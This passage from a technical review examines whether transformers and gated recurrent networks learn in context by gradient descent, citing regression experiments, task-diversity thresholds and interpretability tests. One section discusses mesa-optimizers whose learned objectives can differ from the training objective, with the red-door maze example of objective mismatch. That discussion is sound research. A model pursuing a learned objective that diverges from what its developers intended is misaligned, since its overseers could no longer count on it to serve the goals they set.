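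The trained transformers' errors are more informative. The transformers could do linear regression in context without having trained on it, but not very well. They had learned to pair every token with the next one. When inputs and labels alternate, this pairs each input with its label, but also each label with the next, unrelated input, so ten examples give ten useful pairs and nine false ones. Least squares with the same false pairs had a similar error, which also rose at first before falling. Adding a trained separator token between the examples considerably reduced the transformers' error. There would be no obvious reason for them to fail in this way if they were using an entirely different method.

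The mesa-layer provided another check on whether deep transformers approximate least squares over many layers. If they do, a single mesa-layer, which solves the least-squares problem in one step, should be able to replace most of those layers. A network with one softmax layer for the pairing and one mesa-layer for the regression outperformed the seven-layer transformers.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove part of this account in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. They show that training leads to a mesa-optimizer under certain conditions on the data. This optimizer recovers the true distribution only if the data also meet a stricter condition, so training can find an optimizer that does not solve the problem.

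The artificial sequences also favour the hypothesis, because every sequence follows a new rule that the network can only learn from its input. In ordinary text, much of what helps predict the next word is the same across documents, so a model can store it in its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues call for more work outside their controlled setting.

### Doubts about pretrained language models

The hypothesis is much less certain for models trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The constructions show this for regression. The second is that the weights of real language models do so on any well-defined task. Shen et al. argue that evidence for the first claim gives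 little support to the second.

Some of their objections concern von Oswald's original regression experiments, in which the transformers were trained directly on in-context learning. The later experiments on next-token prediction partly address these objections, although the sequences still require regression.

Another objection, though a weak one, is that the constructed key and query matrices have far more zeros than those of a real language model. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero. However, the layer uses only the dot products of keys and queries, so applying the same rotation to both fills in the zeros without changing any output.

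The order of the examples provides a better test, because a batch gradient step sums over the examples and gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues put eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, and LLaMA-7B's predictions changed substantially. The model as a whole therefore does not perform an exact batch step.

Sensitivity to order does not rule out every form of gradient descent. The delta rule also depends on order. In the small regression example, one pass with a learning rate of 0.5 gives a prediction of 1 for the query, but 2.25 if the two examples are swapped. Stacked attention layers can depend on order even if each one takes a gradient step, because earlier examples can't draw on later ones. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common variant, and found the model more sensitive to order than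 either. But these methods updated the language model's own weights, and a small model inside its activations might respond to order differently.

The same limitation affects their comparison of outputs. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on the same examples and tested it without them in the prompt. They compared the accuracy of the predictions and the overlap between the ten most likely next tokens. Predictions from two prompts with the same examples in a different order were closer to each other than to those of the fine-tuned model. In-context learning was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave an accuracy of 0.42, and raising this to 0.69 took 512 examples.

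Shen and colleagues also tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, as a stand-in for the inner model, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a hidden optimizer. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

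In a 2023 paper that Shen and colleagues criticize, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Part of their case is that the formula for linear attention looks like a gradient update. This resemblance is very weak evidence, because adding vkᵀ to a matrix M is always a gradient step on the loss −v · (Mk), whatever the key k and the value v are. Even linear attention with random weights would count as gradient descent by that standard. For the claim to be meaningful, researchers have to specify the loss in advance and show that reducing it helps with the task in the prompt.

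It is also unclear how much learning many prompts require. Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may use examples to recognize a task and then draw on what it already knows. That would explain why a few examples in a prompt can work about as well as fine-tuning on hundreds. The French prompt may work this way. But a model can't already know the new random rule in a regression prompt, so gradient descent could explain regression well even if it explains translation poorly.

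Shen and colleagues tested only transformers and noted that their conclusions might change with the architecture. A hybrid such as Qwen3.5 would be easier to examine in one respect, because we know in advance which matrices its gradient steps update. One could save these matrices after the model processes the examples, restore them before a query without examples, and measure how much of the improvement remains. The attention layers would need to have no access to the examples, since otherwise they could supply the answer themselves.

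### GRIL on ordinary text

Tian and colleagues also trained GRIL as a language model. They trained four recurrent models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same procedure and budget. The table gives their perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 134.3 | 15.10 |
| Mamba-2 | 129.0 | 15.77 |
| GRIL | 127.8 | 16.77 |
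| TTT-Linear | 124.4 | 17.51 |

GRIL can evidently learn to predict text, but its perplexity was about 11% higher than that of Gated DeltaNet-2, which had 5% more parameters. Tian and colleagues tested only one dataset and one model size.

These numbers do not show that GRIL performs gradient descent on text. Its match with a gradient step depends on a fixed order of inputs and labels, but each window in a Wikipedia article contains just three adjacent tokens. GRIL still multiplies trained functions of these tokens and adds the products to its state, but these products need not be the gradient of any useful prediction error. Tian and colleagues could compare the trained weights with a known solution for regression, but no such solution exists for text.

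Explicit gradient steps don't consistently go with a better ranking either. TTT-Linear takes them by design and has the highest perplexity. Mamba-2 adds new content without first computing an error, and has lower perplexity than both TTT-Linear and GRIL. Gated DeltaNet-2, which corrects errors, has the lowest perplexity, but it also has gates that the others lack. The four models differ in too many ways to tell from perplexity what the gradient step contributes.

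On a recall task with sequences of 131,000 tokens, GRIL reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for Mamba. The task used only 30 different symbols, so there were few pairs to remember even in sequences this long. Storing key-value products is enough to solve such a task, whether or not one interprets them as gradients. Tian and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when networks like GRIL stay close to gradient descent at larger scales.

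## What to expect of future architectures

Developers have changed the sequence layers of language models several times and will probably do so again. If a future model drops attention altogether, one might expect it to lose any ability to optimize in context. The results on gated networks suggest otherwise, by a short argument:

1. A gradient step on the examples in a prompt needs products of inputs.
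2. Architectures that compete with the transformer contain such products.
3. Replacing attention would therefore not remove the capacity for in-context optimization.

The algebra of in-context gradient descent requires products between inputs, but ordinary hidden units can approximate these without built-in multiplication. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs learned regression that way.

The claim about competing architectures describes current models and could become false, but there is some reason to expect it to last. Zucchet and colleagues point out that Mamba performs worse when the matrix that writes to its state no longer depends on the input, and suggest that a weaker bias towards linear attention may be part of the cause. Products between inputs also improve recall, so developers have reasons to keep them that are unrelated to gradient descent.

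The conclusion seems right, but an architecture that can implement gradient descent won't necessarily learn to do so. The LSTM can implement it, at least approximately, but training does not find the solution. In small gated networks trained on regression tasks, the trained weights show that training does find it. For large models trained on text, the evidence is still inconclusive for both attention and recurrence. So removing attention doesn't ensure that a model won't optimize in context, and a model whose writes and reads use products may still not do so.

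A large model might also rely on lookup. von Oswald and colleagues compare least squares with the induction head, a two-layer attention mechanism that finds earlier inputs similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. The error of such matching generally grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs, whereas the error of well-tuned linear regression stays constant if the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. On their artificial sequences, matching got worse as the dimension rose, while least squares hardly changed. That favours regression for high-dimensional numerical problems, but lookup works well on the repeated names and phrases that fill ordinary text.

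### Varied training tasks

Whether training finds a general method also depends on the data. In most of the regression experiments, every prompt had a new rule, so memorizing rules would not have helped. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew the rules from a fixed pool and varied its size. Their main transformer had eight layers and took up to 16 noisy examples with eight-dimensional inputs.

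With a fixed pool, the lowest possible training loss comes from memorizing all the rules w₁, …, w_M and averaging them according to how well they fit the prompt:

ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ, where pⱼ is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wⱼ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The best method for completely new rules is ridge regression.

In the small example from earlier, suppose the pool contains only the rules (1, 1) and (2, 0), and σ² is 0.25. The rules' squared errors on the two examples add up to 2 and 1, so the rules get weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The memorizing method then predicts about 2.1 for the query, while ridge regression predicts about 0.7, which is closer to the correct answer of 0. The memorizing method can never predict less than 2 here, however many examples it sees, because neither rule in the pool does.

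With pools of up to about 64 rules, the transformer's errors matched those of the memorizing method. It did very well on rules from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools it moved towards ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues trained on more prompts from the same pools, the memorizing grew stronger only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Above the threshold, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Lack of repetition does not obviously explain this, since each rule in a pool of 32,768 appeared about 3,900 times in the standard run of 128 million prompts.

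The threshold rose only moderately with dimension, to roughly 2¹⁵ rules in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32. Covering the space of possible rules would take exponentially more. A network can therefore learn a method that works for all linear rules from a tiny sample of them.

A four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorize more rules. But widening the eight-layer model made no difference, so the effect may level off. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

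Raventós and colleagues tested only transformers. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs and Mixers made a similar switch as their pools of training tasks grew, so the need for varied tasks probably doesn't come from attention. The result is harder to apply to language models because there is no agreed way to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

### State, depth and layout

A recurrent network also needs enough state for the sums. With 100 inputs and one label, the sum of labels times inputs takes 100 numbers, and the matrix S that later steps use has 5,050 distinct entries. One 128 × 128 state matrix, the size in the smaller Qwen3.5 model, has 16,384 entries. So modern states are large enough for fairly large regression problems, provided the layer can write the right products to them and the rest of the text doesn't overwrite them.

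A model's depth limits how many gradient descent steps it can take. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments on sequences, the error fell quickly as they added linear attention layers, but six layers still did not match the exact solution from a single mesa-layer. A future architecture could make up for limited depth by running the same layers repeatedly, writing out intermediate steps, or using a more powerful update.

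The remaining condition is that the network must bring the factors of each product together. It can learn to do this to some extent. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers learned to pair neighbouring observations. When each observation revealed only part of the simulated system's state, the first layer also kept earlier observations, and a linear readout could recover the last four. For sequences with nonlinear rules, the early hidden layers learned features that made the remaining problem linear. A recurrent network with a short convolution could similarly gather neighbouring tokens, but in ordinary text the relevant factors may be far apart.

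### Does this count as mesa-optimization?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The base objective is the training loss, which the developers choose. The mesa-objective is whatever the trained model optimizes, and it can differ from the base objective.

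Good results are not enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap.

A network that fits a predictor over several layers looks like a small mesa-optimizer, because it searches among weight vectors with the squared error on the examples as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues, from whom von Oswald and colleagues take the term, count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search among parameters for better ones. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald presented the broader hypothesis that next-token prediction itself works by gradient-based mesa-optimization. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the commenter davidad, who saw the group's 2022 regression results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers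 are real in practice".

The same post quotes another commenter, nostalgebraist, who finds the label "vacuous" for a system that can't adapt to a change of objective. One can describe any program as optimizing something by picking a function that is highest when the program does what it does. On this view, the networks perform one fixed calculation that happens to equal a gradient step on the squared error, and they contain no general procedure for gradient descent that could take a different loss.

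The algebra supports the objection for a single step from zero weights. The update is also a gradient step towards a larger Σᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ), which rewards large predictions with the same sign as the label, so the network's predictions could not show which objective it has. The predictions differ after a second step. In the small example, they are 1.25 for the squared error and 5 for the other objective. A network that takes several steps must therefore compute something equivalent to its errors on the examples, and it is more reasonable to say that it has an objective.

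Changing the objective may not be hard either. Tian and colleagues show that the gradient for classification is an error multiplied by an input, as in regression, so the same kind of write works if the network can supply the right error. A network that switched between the two errors depending on the prompt would largely answer nostalgebraist's objection. The regression experiments could not reveal such a switch because they used a single loss.

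The memorizing method fits the wording of the definition better than a gradient step does. It scores every rule in the pool by its squared error and gives the most weight to the best. Raventós and colleagues compared their transformers' predictions, not their mechanisms. If the transformers did work like this inside, they were arguably searching on both sides of the threshold, and more varied training only widened the search. Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that his paper's definition is "very mechanistic".

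Even if the label applies, fitting a predictor is very different from pursuing a goal in the world. The squared error measures how well a rule fits the pairs in the prompt. It doesn't rank future events, and the network doesn't select outputs for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and methods generalize to the real world. Such an optimizer would need to represent the consequences of its outputs and choose among them. Multiplication between inputs might help with that, but the regression results don't show that any network does it.

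Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a mismatch between objectives with an imagined agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might head for other red objects. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers showed a similar mismatch on regression prompts. Fitting every pair of neighbouring tokens had suited their training sequences, but on the new task it made them fit false pairs, though the only harm was a larger prediction error.

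Hubinger and colleagues also tried to predict when mesa-optimizers would appear. In their simplest model, training has a budget P of optimization to spend on N kinds of problem that have nothing in common. It can spend f(x) on finding a model that does an amount x of optimization by itself, and divide the rest among the problems. Each problem then receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

Increasing x is worthwhile as long as the extra effort it takes, f′(x), is less than N. More varied problems therefore favour models that do their own optimization.

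Raventós and colleagues' results broadly fit this, if ridge regression counts as the more general inner optimizer. The effect of weight decay also fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a preference for simple models makes mesa-optimization more likely. But they expected larger models to be more likely to contain mesa-optimizers, whereas larger transformers in the experiments needed more varied tasks before they switched to ridge regression. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that memory that carries over between steps, as in a recurrent network, makes mesa-optimization easier. If so, replacing attention with recurrence is unlikely to prevent it.

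### How to look for the algorithm

Researchers looking for in-context optimization in a transformer often start with its attention patterns, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. A gated recurrent network has no such patterns, and Zucchet and colleagues' experiments showed that very different weights can compute the same function. Testing what function a network computes therefore carries over to new architectures better than inspecting its attention patterns or weights.

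One such test is to change the label of a single example by 1 and record how much the prediction changes. The table gives the results for the small example with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Method | Effect of the first label | Effect of the second label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax average of the labels | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| One batch gradient step | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two batch gradient steps | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
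| One pass of online gradient descent | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Least squares | −1 | 2 | 0 |

For all of these methods, the prediction is the sum of the labels (2 and 1), each multiplied by its effect. The effects contain much more information than the prediction alone, and we can measure them without knowing where the network stores anything. In a language model, we could replace the answer in one example and measure how the probabilities of the next answer change, though this test would be cruder.

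Another test is to reverse the signs of both the input and the label of one example. A linear rule without a constant term fits the reversed example as well as the original, so least squares and gradient descent from zero give the same prediction. Lookup by similarity generally gives a different one, because the reversed input resembles different queries.

Comparing polynomial coefficients is more thorough but practical only for tiny networks. With 128 numbers per token instead of Zucchet and colleagues' four, each output would have about 12 million coefficients. Many real layers also are not polynomials.

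None of these tests shows how the network reaches its answer, so it also helps to look for the algorithm's intermediate quantities. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear readouts on the outputs of each layer. The next observation was easier to recover from deeper layers and with longer contexts, and so was the current input corrected for the uneven spread of earlier inputs. Many algorithms would produce better predictions in later layers, so the first result isn't surprising. The corrected input is better evidence because few other methods would need it.

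An even more convincing test would be to change the sum in the state and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. In the small example, changing the stored sum from (3, 1) to (3, 2) should raise the one-step prediction from 2.5 to 3.5.

Such experiments might be easier on a fixed-size state, because everything the layer retains from the prompt is in a known place. Researchers could check the whole state for the sums that a gradient step needs, or replace it with the state from another prompt.

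However, a fixed-size state can still be large. If each head keeps its own matrix, the recurrent layers of the smaller Qwen3.5 model hold about 12.6 million numbers. The state also mixes the examples together, so different examples can produce the same sum. The sum (3, 1) could equally have come from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 3 and 1. In a softmax layer, each token keeps its own key and value, so researchers can remove a single token and see what changes. A fixed-size state is probably easier to check for a particular summary, but stored tokens are easier to trace back to their source.

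### Attention or multiplication in a new architecture

To compare the two explanations fairly, we need to state each as a claim that could turn out to be false. On the attention view, in-context learning depends on looking up stored tokens by their similarity to the query. On the multiplication view, it depends on writing products to a state and multiplying that state by the query. Regression with new rules is a better test than copying or recall, because a multiplicative network with a small state should fail at copying and recall on either view.

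| Test | Attention view | Multiplication view |
|---|---|---|
| Remove softmax and stored tokens but keep both products | Regression becomes much worse | Little change if the state is large enough |
| Remove one product from a recurrent network without attention | Poor results before and after | Good results before, poor results after |
| Retrain on longer prompts with the same state size | Improvement stops once the state can't hold the separate examples | Improvement continues if the sums fit |
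| Raise the dimension and keep the number of examples per dimension fixed | Error rises steeply | Error changes little if state and depth are sufficient |
| Change one label by 1 | Effects between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 | Effects can be negative or greater than 1 |

The last two predictions of the attention view assume pure lookup. But a softmax transformer can also behave almost like linear attention, in which case both views predict the same result. A network with attention but no multiplication is hard to build, because attention multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the query. New architectures that multiply inputs but store no tokens will therefore be the most informative.

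The experiments on small gated networks already favour the multiplication view in the first two tests. A larger test would need a new rule for every prompt, or a pool of rules well above the diversity threshold. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the network had memorized its training rules. The networks should also have equal amounts of state and receive each input and its label in the same token.

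Tong and Pehlevan's networks succeeded in eight dimensions without built-in products, so the strict form of the multiplication view, that a network needs them, is false. The weaker form, that built-in products let a network learn with much less training, especially in high dimensions, could still be wrong. Strong evidence against it would be an architecture without built-in products that learned 100-dimensional regression from long prompts with about as much training as Mamba or a transformer.
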